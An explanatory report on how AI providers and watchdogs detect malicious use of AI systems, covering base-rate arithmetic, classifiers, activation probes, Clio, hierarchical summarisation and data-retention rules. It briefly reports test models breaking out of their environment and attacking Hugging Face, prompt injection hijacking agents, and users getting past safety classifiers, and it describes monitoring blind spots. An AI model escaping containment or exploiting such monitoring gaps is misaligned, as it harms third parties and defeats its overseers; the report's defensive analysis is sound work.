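# Detecting malicious deployment of AI systems: monitoring approaches and their limits

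## What is a malicious deployment of AI, and who can see one?

Malicious deployment of AI means using an AI system for a purpose that its operator knows to be harmful or deceptive. The operator is whoever gives the system its task, and may be a criminal gang, an intelligence service or an individual. People use AI systems to break into computer networks, manipulate markets, run scams, cheat in online games and spread covert propaganda in news feeds. Watchdogs are the organizations that try to detect such uses, including teams inside AI companies, regulators, social networks, banks, research groups and newsrooms.

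Many of these systems run on a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to answer requests with text or computer code. The company that runs the model and receives the requests is the provider. Customers can type into a chat window or connect their own software with an API key, a secret code that lets the software send requests billed to the key's owner. Connected software can work as an agent, an AI system that carries out many steps towards a goal with little human input, using tools such as a browser or an email account. Open-weight models don't need a provider, because anyone can download one and run it on their own machines, where the developer can't see how it is used.

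Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a range of misuse that the company, which makes the Claude models, disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026: cyberattacks, influence campaigns, surveillance projects, scams, biological misuse, weapons development, and attempts to copy its models by training other models on their answers. The people responsible ranged from suspected state groups and spyware vendors to lone activists. Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable and warns that they are not typical.

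### What the definition leaves out

Whether a deployment is malicious depends on what the operator knows, not on how much damage follows. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction, between operators who deploy an agent to cause harm and operators who never sought the harm their agent causes. In one of its examples, an agent told to reduce customer cancellations sends more and more guilt-laden messages because they work, and customers end up harassed. In another, a badly configured price checker floods a stranger's server with requests. Both are accidents, though the damage is real and the operator may have to answer for it.

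Hijacked agents are harder to classify. A browsing agent can read an instruction that an attacker has planted in a web page and begin sending out private data, though its operator meant no harm. Chocron and colleagues count this as unintentional harm. The coding rules of *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, would more likely classify it as misuse by a third party, a label that covers an attacker acting on or through a system. Under either label, a watchdog that traces a hijacked agent to its account will find an innocent customer.

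An AI can also act against its operator's wishes when nobody means any harm. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit vulnerable software. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reported that the models broke out of the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor, who rejects headlines calling the agent "rogue" because, in his view, it did what OpenAI had asked and cheated to do it. Whether or not the agent was rogue, nobody at OpenAI wanted a break-in at Hugging Face, so this was not malicious deployment.

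In misuse, by contrast, the harmful aim comes from the user, so a system can do harm while following its instructions faithfully, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out. Misuse and disobedience can also occur together, for instance when a criminal's agent goes further than the criminal wanted.

That leaves lawful use that many people dislike. In June 2026 OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* described a group of ChatGPT accounts, probably Chinese, that produced comments and images blaming AI data centres for higher electricity bills. An American householder could use ChatGPT to make the same complaint without doing anything wrong. OpenAI calls the debate legitimate and objected only to the concealment. Its *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) defines covert influence operations as deceptive attempts to sway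 opinion or politics by people who hide their identity or intentions. Judging accounts by deception rather than opinion is especially important here because OpenAI needs data centres and so has a stake in the debate.

### Three questions a detector may answer

A detector can be a person reading logs or a classifier, a model that sorts items into classes such as "possibly harmful" and "not". Before asking how accurate a detector is, we need to know whether it is meant to detect that an AI is acting, that the act is harmful, or that someone intended the harm. People often confuse these, but establishing one does not establish the others.

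If an investment fund runs a trading bot and has told the exchange about it, software that recognises machine-speed orders will correctly detect that a program is trading, but this is no evidence of wrongdoing. If a man in a call centre talks a pensioner out of her savings, harm and intent are both plain, but there is no AI, and a detector of synthetic voices would classify his voice as genuine. A bank might also hire a firm to attack its network with an AI agent, so that the bank can repair weak points before a real attacker finds them. In this kind of penetration test, the AI takes the same steps an attacker would, and only the contract shows that nobody intends harm.

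Real cases can be messier than these. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations*, published in October 2026, describes a Russian campaign in Latin America that ran a fake research organisation, the Social Research Center. According to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026), the centre recruited local people who apparently did not know whom they worked for, and much of what it published was their own original research. The operators used ChatGPT for other tasks, including making fake leaked documents. A test for AI-written text would have classed much of the centre's output as human-written, and an interviewer would have found the researchers sincere. The operation was still a malicious deployment because its operators knew its purpose.

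*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) explains that the MIT AI Risk Repository, a public collection of AI risks, classifies causes by entity, intentionality and timing. Whether an AI caused a risk is therefore recorded separately from whether the cause was intentional.

Intent is usually the hardest of the three to establish. *Behavioral Integrity Verification for AI Agent Skills* (2026) used a language model to classify 163,754 irregularities in add-ons that extend what agents can do. The model judged 18.9% of them adversarial and the rest innocent or ambiguous, with "insufficient evidence" as one of the categories. These are a model's guesses about motive, so the exact split deserves little weight. Still, not every irregularity is an attack, and because malicious activity is rare, most of the people flagged by even an accurate detector may be innocent.

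### Four places to watch from

Providers see requests and answers. Chocron and colleagues assume that a provider logs each with its time, session and account, but the provider does not see the agent's tools, what the agent does in the outside world, or any rewriting of text before it reaches the model.

The provider's logs can reveal a lot about an operation outside the model, because they include results from an agent's tools, which the model often needs to choose its next step. Anthropic identified more than 20 organisations that a Russian espionage group had targeted, and an alias that one of the group's members used. But the account in the logs may not belong to the culprit. In another Anthropic case, extortionists stole API keys during their break-ins and used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations, so tracing the key would have led an investigator to a victim.

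A provider may also see only part of an operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that operators combine AI with ordinary websites and social media accounts, and may use different models at different stages. Many requests are dual use, meaning they can serve good or bad purposes. Goldstein and Sastry (2024), in *The PPOu Framework*, observe that it is often hard to call a single piece of text malicious without knowing how it spreads and whom it affects.

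The platform is where the AI acts, such as a social network, an exchange, a bank or a game. Its staff see accounts and their activity. Victims and network defenders, who guard an organisation's computers, see effects such as missing money or strange incoming traffic. Outside researchers and journalists can study public traces such as posts, websites, criminal forums and leaked chats. They can also go and interview people. Goldstein and Sastry mention a CNN investigation which found that hired propagandists in Ghana worked from phones and shared a rent-free apartment, details that technical evidence alone would probably not have revealed.

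Evidence of a malicious deployment can be scattered, as in this hypothetical case. A gang opens an account with an AI provider under a false name and builds an agent that runs 40 profiles on a dating app and chats with 600 people. After some weeks of affectionate messages, the agent recommends a cryptocurrency site that the gang also built, and some of those people send money.

| Watcher | Sees | Does not see |
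|---|---|---|
| Provider | One account with thousands of requests for loving messages; the gang's instruction to bring up an investment | The dating profiles; whether anybody paid |
| Platform (the dating app) | 40 profiles, their messages, signs that they share devices; complaints from users | The instructions behind the messages; which model wrote them, if any; the payments |
| Victim | One charming correspondent, one website, one loss | The other 599 conversations; whether a person or a program is writing |
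| Outside researcher | The investment site and its registration record; victims' posts on public forums | Private messages; the provider's logs; the full number of victims |

The victim knows that harm has occurred. The provider knows that an AI is acting and has the gang's instruction, which is the closest thing to a written statement of intent, though even that could pass for a request from a novelist or a marketing firm. Nobody in the table has both the victim's information and the provider's. Chocron and colleagues call this an observability gap, and the Hugging Face break-in is an example. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, contained it and went to the police without knowing whose models were responsible. OpenAI separately noticed odd activity in its own test. The explanation came only when the two investigations were connected.

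Investigators can trace an agent to an account by hand, using platform records, financial trails and court orders. Chocron and colleagues accept that this is good enough for single incidents, but they worry about volume because every case requires its own inquiry across several organisations. They propose a shortcut in which an authorised body, such as the police or a platform's abuse team, places a distinctive marker in something the agent will read. The provider is then asked to find the account by searching a narrow window of its logs for that marker.

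This only works if a provider has logs to search. If the gang had run an open-weight model on its own computers, the first row of the table would be empty. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, warn that attackers can move their use of AI offline in this way, beyond any oversight. If attackers rent the same model from a hosting company, their requests pass through the host's systems. Chocron and colleagues argue that even malicious operators tend to choose hosted models, which are easier to use and more capable. They are probably right about the convenience, but their evidence is a set of known incidents, and incidents on hosted models are the ones that providers can catch.

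### Could be used, and is used

A laboratory demonstration that a model can write a convincing scam message does not show that scammers use the model. Goldstein and Sastry built their framework around this difference. It separates three stages: whether a system can be used for a given malicious purpose at all (plausibility), how well it serves that purpose (performance), and whether people use it that way in practice (observed use).

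At the plausibility stage, testers act as attackers, a practice called red-teaming, and see what they can get the system to do, ideally before its release. One success is enough to show that a misuse is plausible. A failed attempt doesn't rule it out, because a better-worded request or an extra tool might have worked.

Performance concerns whether a criminal would find the system worth using, which depends on its quality, reliability and cost, and above all on the alternatives. Goldstein and Sastry describe an exercise in which MIT students got a chatbot to suggest four possible pandemic pathogens. Policymakers took notice, but nobody had checked whether a search engine would have worked as well, and later studies that made such comparisons had more mixed results. In a more informative experiment, researchers sent human-written and AI-written letters to 7,132 American state legislators, who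 answered the AI-written ones only a few percent less often. The technique would therefore work for someone who wanted to fake public opinion, though the experiment did not test whether anyone was doing so.

Evidence of observed use comes from monitoring by providers, investigations by journalists and researchers, and databases of incidents. Goldstein and Sastry want to know what AI is used for, who uses it and how often, because any of these can differ from what analysts expected. In the 1980s, for example, American officials feared that public encryption code would help the Soviets break into US networks, but instead criminals used encryption to hide.

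The evidence for a single harm can be uneven, as it is for voice-cloning fraud. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which listeners mistook cloned voices for the real speaker 80% of the time. Documented cases of executives who transferred millions to impostors show that criminals use the technique. But Bengio and colleagues find little systematic data on how common such crimes are, partly because embarrassed victims keep quiet.

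*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) rates the incident evidence for fraud and cyberattacks as strong, but for catastrophic risks it finds mainly capability tests and expert judgement. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* notes that some definitions of an "AI incident" include harm that could have happened but did not. A rising incident count may therefore combine actual and potential harm.

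Before all of these stages, someone has to think of Y. Goldstein and Sastry give the example of an AI that breaks into air traffic radio with a synthetic voice and causes crashes. Nobody will test whether the voice would fool pilots unless someone first raises the possibility.

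## Why can an accurate detector still produce mostly false alarms?

Malicious accounts are rare, so a detector that wrongly flags only a tiny share of millions of innocent accounts can still flag more innocent accounts than malicious ones. The base rate, π, is the share of all activity that is malicious. The detection rate, s, is the share of malicious cases that the detector flags (machine-learning papers call it recall). The false positive rate, f, is the share of innocent cases that it wrongly flags. Precision, the share of flagged cases that are malicious, matters most to whoever has to act on a flag.

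Precision follows from the other three. A fraction π of all cases is malicious and the detector flags s of those, so true alarms make up πs of the total. The remaining 1 − π are innocent and the detector flags f of them, so false alarms make up (1 − π)f. Dividing true alarms by all alarms gives:

precision = πs / (πs + (1 − π)f)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a provider has 10 million accounts, of which 100 (1 in 100,000) are malicious. Its detector flags 95% of malicious accounts and 0.1% of innocent ones. It therefore flags 95 malicious accounts and about 10,000 innocent ones, so its precision, the share of flagged accounts that are malicious, is just under 1%. At ten minutes each, checking every flagged account would take a reviewer about 1,700 hours.

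A detector that caught all 100 would still have a precision of about 1%, whereas cutting the false positive rate to 0.01% would raise precision to almost 9%. Accuracy, the share of all cases that a detector gets right, is a poor guide here. The detector in the example classifies 99.9% of accounts correctly, but one that never flagged anybody would classify 99.999% correctly.

### The base-rate fallacy

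Computer security researchers have known about this problem for decades. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) illustrates it with a medical test that is 99% accurate for a disease affecting 1 person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill. Most people guess far higher because they ignore how rare the disease is, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy.

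Axelsson then imagined a small office network that produces a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each touching ten records. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be genuine. With 100 false alarms a day, only about 2% of all alarms would be genuine, and Axelsson expected staff to start ignoring them long before that point. Studies of operators in power stations and paper mills suggested that most stop trusting an alarm that is wrong half the time. Axelsson acknowledged that the intrusion numbers were assumptions, but several of the detectors he reviewed had false positive rates ten to a thousand times too high for his scenario.

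The base-rate fallacy persisted after that paper. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, found that the field still lacked a clear idea of how low a false alarm rate has to be. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) described a detector for malicious computer commands that produced far more false positives than its developers expected, an excess they only later traced to the base rate.

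*The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) cites measurements by Yang and colleagues at a working security centre, which received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. Only 0.01% were true attacks, or about 2 to 13 a day. Another 27% were attempts that did not lead to a break-in. In 49% of alerts, a detection rule had correctly matched the behaviour it was written to find, but the behaviour had a business reason. Better pattern matching would not remove those alerts, because the rule has no information about why someone acted.

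### A second check

A provider can reduce false alarms by running a second, more careful check on the accounts the first one flags. Suppose the second check in the example flags 90% of the malicious accounts it receives and 1% of the innocent ones. About 86 malicious accounts and 100 innocent ones remain, so precision rises to about 46%, and the reviewer's time falls from 1,700 hours to about 31. However, the second check misses nine or ten malicious accounts that the first one caught. It can be slow and expensive, since it runs on only one account in a thousand.

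| Stage (illustrative) | Malicious accounts | Innocent accounts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All accounts | 100 | 9,999,900 | 0.001% |
| Flagged by the first check | 95 | about 10,000 | 0.9% |
| Flagged by both, with independent mistakes | about 86 | about 100 | 46% |
| Flagged by both, with the same false alarms | about 86 | about 10,000 | 0.8% |

The last row shows the danger. A 1% false positive rate applies to innocent accounts in general, but the second check receives only those that already looked suspicious. If the first check flags professional penetration testers because their requests resemble a criminal's, a second check trained on the same examples will probably flag them too. Even if the errors overlapped only partly, and the second check wrongly flagged 30% of the innocent accounts it received, precision would be under 3%.

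*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested a two-stage system at Anthropic that blocks help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The first stage takes little compute and reads signals inside the model as it writes. A separate language model then examines whatever looks suspicious. On a month of real traffic from December 2025, the first stage sent about 5.5% of it to the second and the whole system flagged 0.05%, so the second stage cleared about 99% of what it received.

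Cunningham and colleagues also found that the errors of these two different detectors were more independent than those of two similar ones, and that combining the two detectors stopped more attacks at the same refusal rate. Because they compared errors on red-team attacks, this is good evidence that the detectors miss different attacks, but weaker evidence that they wrongly flag different innocent people.

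### Combining weak signals

The same arithmetic is easier to follow in odds, which compare the chance that an account is malicious with the chance that it is innocent. In the example, the odds start at 1 to 99,999. Each piece of evidence multiplies them by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often that evidence appears among malicious accounts than among innocent ones. For a flag from the first check, the ratio is 95% divided by 0.1%, or 950. For a flag from the second, it is 90. Multiplying the starting odds by both ratios gives 0.86 to 1, which is equivalent to the 46% chance of malice in the table.

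Weak signals can therefore add up, even when none of them alone would justify more than a brief look. Suppose that five independent signs are each ten times as common among malicious accounts as among legitimate ones. Finding all five in one account multiplies the odds that it is malicious by 100,000, which raises them from 1 in 100,000 to about even.

The signs are independent if, among innocent accounts, having one does not make another more likely, and the same is true among malicious accounts. Suppose the five signs are a foreign internet address, a foreign bank card, activity at odd hours, a new device, and messages in a language unusual for the account's home country. A student who has just moved abroad may show all five. After the foreign address is detected, the other four signs add little evidence, and the true odds may stay close to 1 in 10,000. A system that multiplies the odds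 by ten for each sign would overstate them because it counts the move five times.

A watchdog can also wait to see whether more signals arrive before it acts. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes such waiting-time policies because acting on every signal is costly and ignoring them all makes the detector useless. The drawback is that a real attacker keeps working during the wait.

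Waiting for more evidence makes more sense when an attacker needs many requests. In its July 2026 safety documentation for GPT-5.6, OpenAI worries less about one dangerous answer getting past one layer of defence, because it expects someone building a biological weapon to need repeated, tailored help. If a monitor had an independent 50% chance of catching each of ten requests, all ten would get through about once in a thousand tries. But a trick that gets past a monitor once may well work again, so the real chance of all ten getting through is probably higher.

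Innocent users who send many requests also accumulate flags. If each request had an independent 0.05% chance of a false alarm, someone who sent a thousand would have a 39% chance of at least one. A false positive rate is therefore hard to interpret unless we know whether it is measured per request or per user.

### The rates that providers publish

Cunningham and colleagues' 0.05% is a flag rate, the share of all queries that the system would refuse, rightly or wrongly. An earlier version refused 0.38%. Since almost all traffic is innocent, the false positive rate cannot be much higher than 0.05%. However, the flag rate alone is not enough to calculate precision. If 1 query in 100,000 were malicious and the system caught every one, 98% of its flags would still be false.

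When Anthropic launched its Fable 5 model in June 2026, it reported that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average and sometimes caught harmless requests. This figure isn't directly comparable to the 0.05% rate, because a session can contain many requests and Anthropic had deliberately made these safeguards broad.

In July 2025, OpenAI published precision and detection rates for the monitors on ChatGPT agent, a system that browses and carries out tasks for users. A quick classifier found 96% of conversations about biology, and 74% of what it flagged was about biology. A slower monitor then looked for dangerous content, catching 84% of it in testing, and 65% of its flags were correct. Both precisions are far higher than the 1% in the example, but biology is a common topic, and OpenAI tested the second monitor on a set of hard cases, including attacks that an earlier version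 had missed. Dangerous requests are much rarer in ordinary traffic, which lowers precision, but innocent ones are easier to recognise, which raises it, so the second monitor's precision there could be above or below 65%.

Reversed bans are further evidence of errors. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 11.4 million banned accounts, 398,000 appeals and 42,000 reversals for January to June 2026. Anthropic had banned 1.45 million accounts in the previous six months. Reversals come to about 11% of appeals but only 0.4% of bans. Neither figure is a false positive rate, because some wrongly banned customers never appeal and some bans have nothing to do with malicious deployment, such as those for using Anthropic's services from unsupported regions. Still, the number of reversals suggests that many people probably should not have lost their accounts.

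### Choosing the threshold

Most detectors give each case a score and flag those that score above a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more malicious cases but also flags more innocent ones. A ROC curve shows this trade-off by plotting the detection rate against the false positive rate. Changing the threshold selects a different point on the same curve, while improving the detector shifts the whole curve.

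How many checks to run before acting depends on how much harm each mistake does. Acting makes sense when the odds that a case is malicious exceed the harm of a false alarm divided by the harm of a miss. If missing an attack is 1,000 times as bad as wrongly blocking a request, blocking is worthwhile at odds above 1 to 1,000. After the first check in the example, the odds are about 1 to 105, so blocking is justified. A ban does more harm to an innocent customer. If a miss is only ten times as bad as a wrong ban, those odds are too low, and the watchdog should wait for the second check.

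Anthropic made this kind of trade-off when it released Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the company expected many false positives and accepted them because misuse in biology could be catastrophic. Each mistake also did fairly little harm, since a less capable model answered the blocked questions. By August, after rewriting the classifier's rules and retraining it, Anthropic had cut these diversions by about 85% in its tests. For API customers, OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes another measure short of a ban. If signals of suspicious activity reach certain thresholds, OpenAI may temporarily limit access to the model while it reviews the activity.

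Alarms can fall without the detector improving. In *Made with Fable 5.1* (September 2026), Anthropic told programmers to expect about 60% fewer interruptions per session from its cybersecurity safeguards. Part of the reduction came from a policy change that allowed the model to search for software vulnerabilities. Yet Anthropic also chose a wider safety margin for the new model, blocking some requests that are probably harmless, because the model was better at hacking and a missed malicious request would do more harm.

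### Scarce labels and changing attackers

These calculations need values for s and f, which can be measured only on cases known to be malicious or innocent. In the example, a reviewer picking accounts at random would have to examine about 100,000 to find one malicious account. Low false positive rates are also hard to verify. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 1 in 100,000, a tester needs roughly 300,000 cases without a single false alarm, and must be sure that all of them are innocent.

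Developers therefore turn to synthetic examples, red-team attacks and cases that earlier detectors caught, each of which is biased. Previously caught cases over-represent careless offenders and omit the attackers nobody caught, so a detector tested on them will look better than it is. OpenAI reported that its GPT-5.6 safeguards caught 93.5% of key red-team prompts in an early test involving new biological threats, but real attackers may not write like red-teamers.

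Attackers also change their methods. In a test conducted for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, detection rates fell sharply when the attacks were new to the intrusion detectors. False alarms did not rise, but Axelsson suspected that this was because the testers had varied the attacks but not the innocent traffic, which also changes in real use.

Fixing a gap in detection can cause more false alarms. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Amazon researchers found a way around the model's cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the technique more than 99% of the time, but it also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding. Security teams often respond to false alarms by adding exclusions, which tell a rule to ignore a particular kind of activity. *The Exclusion Ratchet* finds that these exclusions accumulate and persist, and an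 attacker whose behaviour matches one will raise no alarm.

A watchdog may not notice that its detector is getting worse. If attackers in the example changed their behaviour and the detection rate fell from 95% to 50%, the number of flagged accounts would fall only from about 10,095 to 10,050, so the review team's daily work would look the same.

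## How do AI companies use AI to watch for misuse of their models?

AI providers receive far more requests than people could read, so other AI systems do most of the checking. Reviewing each of the 10 million accounts in the earlier example once, for ten minutes, would take about 1.7 million hours, or a year's work for more than 800 people. Instead, fast automated checks cover almost everything, slower ones cover less, and human reviewers see only a small fraction. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google arrange these steps differently and keep many details secret, but they have described enough to show roughly how such a system works.

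### Checks on single requests and accounts

The first check is usually a classifier, often a small language model trained on examples of harmful and harmless text. It scores each request, and another classifier may score the answer as the main model writes it, so that the provider can cut the answer off partway. Checking the answer helps because a vague request can produce a dangerous reply, and the main model may refuse an alarming one.

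Providers can also use probes, which read the model's internal activity instead of its text. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, that represent what the model has computed so far. The simplest kind of probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a score:

score = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of activations, w is the list of weights, b is a constant, and σ is a function that converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. Developers choose the weights by training the probe on activations from labeled conversations. The model has to compute its activations anyway, so a probe adds very little computation, which is why Cunningham and colleagues could use this kind of check as their first stage. But activations differ from one model to the next, so developers have to train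 new probes for each model.

Some evidence of misuse comes from the account rather than the conversation. A provider knows how a customer pays, where the connection comes from, and when and how often requests arrive. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes a group of accounts that used ChatGPT to help with phishing (tricking people into giving up passwords or other secrets). The email address behind at least one of the accounts had reportedly also sent phishing messages, which is about the strongest evidence that account data can provide.

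The clues are often weaker. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a few accounts that drafted emails in the name of a Hong Kong consultancy. Their users typed in the simplified characters of mainland China, worked mostly during mainland office hours and connected through VPNs, which hide a user's location. These details helped OpenAI work out where the operators probably were, but a rule that banned everyone who fit this description would also ban many honest people.

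A high volume of requests can also reveal misuse. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) describes how the North Korean hacking group APT45 sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse software vulnerabilities and test ways of exploiting them. But Google also found operators using automated services to open accounts in bulk, so counting requests per account can understate one group's activity. When an API key is stolen, the best clue may be a sudden change in how the account is used.

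### Grouping similar conversations

All of these checks have trouble with acts that are harmful only in combination. The same request to click a button on a web page might come from a programmer testing a site or from a click farm, which cheats advertisers with fake clicks.

One way round this is to look at many conversations at once. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, described a system that Anthropic built to study how people use Claude without having staff read their conversations. It works in four steps:

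1. Claude summarises each conversation, with instructions to leave out names and other identifying details.
2. A second model converts each summary into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers, so they lie close together if we picture each list as a point in space.
3. An algorithm called k-means sorts the points into k groups. It starts with k provisional centres, assigns every point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats until the groups settle.
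4. Claude writes a title and description for each group and arranges related groups under broader headings.

Clio discards any group with too few accounts or conversations, and Claude checks the remaining descriptions for private details before analysts see them. These protections depend on a threshold and on a model following instructions well, so they reduce the risk of a leak but can't mathematically rule it out.

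Grouping helped Anthropic find a network of accounts that used similarly structured prompts to write spam for search engines. The pattern across accounts broke the company's rules, although no single conversation did, and Anthropic removed the network. Clio also exposed mistakes by Anthropic's existing classifiers. According to *What LLM Users Want*, a large number of users had got past a safety classifier to use Claude for sexually explicit role-play. Tamkin and colleagues found that the classifiers also sometimes wrongly flagged job seekers who wanted help with their own CVs and Dungeons & Dragons players who were discussing combat statistics.

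To measure Clio's accuracy, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial conversations in several languages, each on a known topic. Clio put 94% of them in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. This is good evidence that Clio can sort conversations by subject, but the test didn't measure how much misuse Clio would find. Clio may correctly group a fraudster's request for a business letter with thousands of honest ones. The privacy threshold can also hide misuse, because a lone offender with an unusual project may belong to a group too small to meet it.

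Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* describes Clio as a tool for understanding broad trends. The company developed a second method to catch individual offenders by examining one account in depth.

### Summarising the summaries

When Anthropic gave Claude the ability to operate a computer in October 2024, it could anticipate some abuses, such as spam, but not all of them. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, February 2025) explains how the company watched for abuses it had not anticipated.

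A language model first summarises each interaction, meaning one request and its answer. An interaction may include images and can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, the word fragments that models process. The summary is only a few hundred tokens long and records what the user wanted, any real-world effects, and details such as the languages used.

The model can then read hundreds of these summaries in a single prompt, usually all for one user, and write a report on the overall pattern. The report breaks down the kinds of use, discusses possible harms and cites representative interactions. It should make a click farm obvious even if no single request revealed it.

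The model also assigns each report to a harm category, which determines whether a person reviews it. Its instructions describe several tiers of harm with examples, but also require it to flag anything plainly harmful that the list omits. Because of this open-ended instruction, the system flagged attempts to buy ingredients and components for explosives, which were not on the list. An ordinary classifier would probably have missed them because it looks for the harms in its training examples.

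If a reviewer agrees that a report looks suspicious, they read the cited interactions and then a random sample of the others. The random sample matters because the model might have picked unrepresentative examples, and a reviewer who read only those would probably accept the report's conclusion.

Sumers and colleagues had staff compare summaries of single interactions with the originals. The staff judged 96% of the summaries accurate enough to decide whether there was harm, and 98% complete enough. At a 4% error rate, a report based on 300 summaries would include about 12 inaccurate ones. These would hardly affect the detection of a click farm, since the other 288 would describe the same activity. Errors matter more when the operator's purpose shows in only one request, or in one line of a very long request.

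The reports are harder to grade because they contain more inference. Sumers and colleagues found them "highly reliable indicators of usage patterns" in practice. They also measured the precision and detection rate of the final flags against reviewers' decisions but published neither number, so the 96% and 98% figures don't measure the system's success at catching misuse. Apart from activity by known testers, the most harmful activity they had seen was a limited amount of advertising spam on online marketplaces.

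### What happens after a flag

Anthropic's *Preventing and monitoring model misuse*, an older account of its practice, describes thresholds at which flags trigger action automatically, while staff audit the classifiers and decide borderline cases. The action can also be narrower than a ban. Before releasing computer use, Anthropic gave itself the option of turning off only that tool for accounts with signs of misuse.

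In serious cases, providers may also share information outside the company. Where it thought this appropriate, Anthropic gave authorities and industry partners intelligence about the operations in its September 2026 threat report. It then used what it had learned to strengthen its safeguards. For example, a study of 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse led Anthropic to update its classifiers and extend its probes to risky behaviour the study had revealed.

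### Blocking now and reviewing later

A check that blocks requests in real time has to run while the user waits, usually on a single conversation. It can prevent harm, but a false alarm interrupts someone's work. A later review can use slower models and compare requests across weeks and accounts. By then the user already has the answer, so the provider can only prevent further misuse.

Reviewing interactions afterwards also requires the provider to have stored them. Many business customers have zero data retention, an arrangement under which the provider does not store their requests and answers. OpenAI acknowledged in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) that its existing checks for these customers judge each interaction separately. A real-time classifier may still work well under this arrangement, but hierarchical summarisation can't, because there are no stored interactions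 to summarise.

According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, the company has since 9 June 2026 required requests and answers to be stored for 30 days on every platform that offers its most capable models. It gave espionage and data extortion as examples of campaigns that its classifiers can recognise only by looking across many requests. Anthropic's *Covered Models* describes the 30 days as a minimum and lists the models concerned, most recently Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic added on 9 November.

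Anthropic's automated systems scan the stored conversations. Staff can't read these conversations by default, but a small group of approved reviewers can open one when, for example, the automated systems flag it. A log they can't alter records each time they do. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it.

The change mainly affected organisations with zero data retention. Anthropic already stored conversations on its consumer plans. Its *How long do you store my organization's data?* gives 30 days as the usual storage limit for API customers, with exceptions for enforcing its rules and complying with the law.

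How much of an operation a provider can see depends on how long it stores data. A thirty-day window would cover the three weeks in which the extortionists used a stolen API key. But the provider would never have all of a three-month romance scam in storage at once, unless an early flag had led it to keep the beginning.

Many companies, especially in regulated industries, objected to the rule, and *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reported that Anthropic was backing away from it. Its replacement for businesses is Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which lets customers keep the data in their own cloud storage. Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of that data and send any flags to the customer (Anthropic, *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*). The scheme was due to roll out in phases from autumn 2026.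 In the meantime, Anthropic lets eligible customers use Fable models with zero data retention for internal business purposes, though its real-time classifiers still check their traffic.

OpenAI had previewed a similar system, Private Safety Processing, on 19 August. It also looks for patterns across stored interactions, but OpenAI receives only a limited signal when the system finds something.

| Arrangement | Who stores the conversations | Who can read a flagged one |
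|---|---|---|
| Ordinary zero data retention | Not the provider | Nobody at the provider |
| Anthropic's default for Fable and Mythos | Anthropic or the cloud platform, for at least 30 days | Approved Anthropic reviewers |
| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, with all options on | The customer | The customer's staff |
| Private Safety Processing | The customer, or OpenAI under the customer's encryption keys | The customer's staff; OpenAI learns only the type and severity of the activity |

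OpenAI makes one exception to zero data retention. It keeps images that its systems flag as possible child sexual abuse material, because US law requires it to report them.

### What the companies disclose

The threat reports these companies published in 2026 describe what operators did in much more detail than how anyone noticed them. OpenAI's reports are the most specific about individual clues. In June, OpenAI matched comments and images from ChatGPT accounts to posts on X, and it learned about one group's strategy from work reports the operators had uploaded for editing. But clues like these mostly show how investigators connected an account to an operation, and they don't show which automated check, if any, first flagged the account.

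OpenAI also acknowledges that it can see little beyond its own service. Its main evidence for the success of a Cambodian romance scam was what the scammers typed into ChatGPT. Their messages suggested that they were talking to hundreds of targets at a time and making thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not verify either claim, and criminals may well exaggerate to their bosses.

Anthropic has published more about its methods than the other two, though mostly in separate technical work such as the papers on Clio and hierarchical summarisation. Its threat reports describe attacks in detail but cover detection only briefly.

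Google's May report drew on Gemini, the company's own research and the work of Mandiant, its subsidiary that helps companies after break-ins, so it could describe AI misuse that didn't involve Google's models. Google wrote much less about its own monitoring. Google Threat Intelligence Group mentioned disabling malicious accounts, and in a companion post Google added only that it also uses classifiers and protections inside the model.

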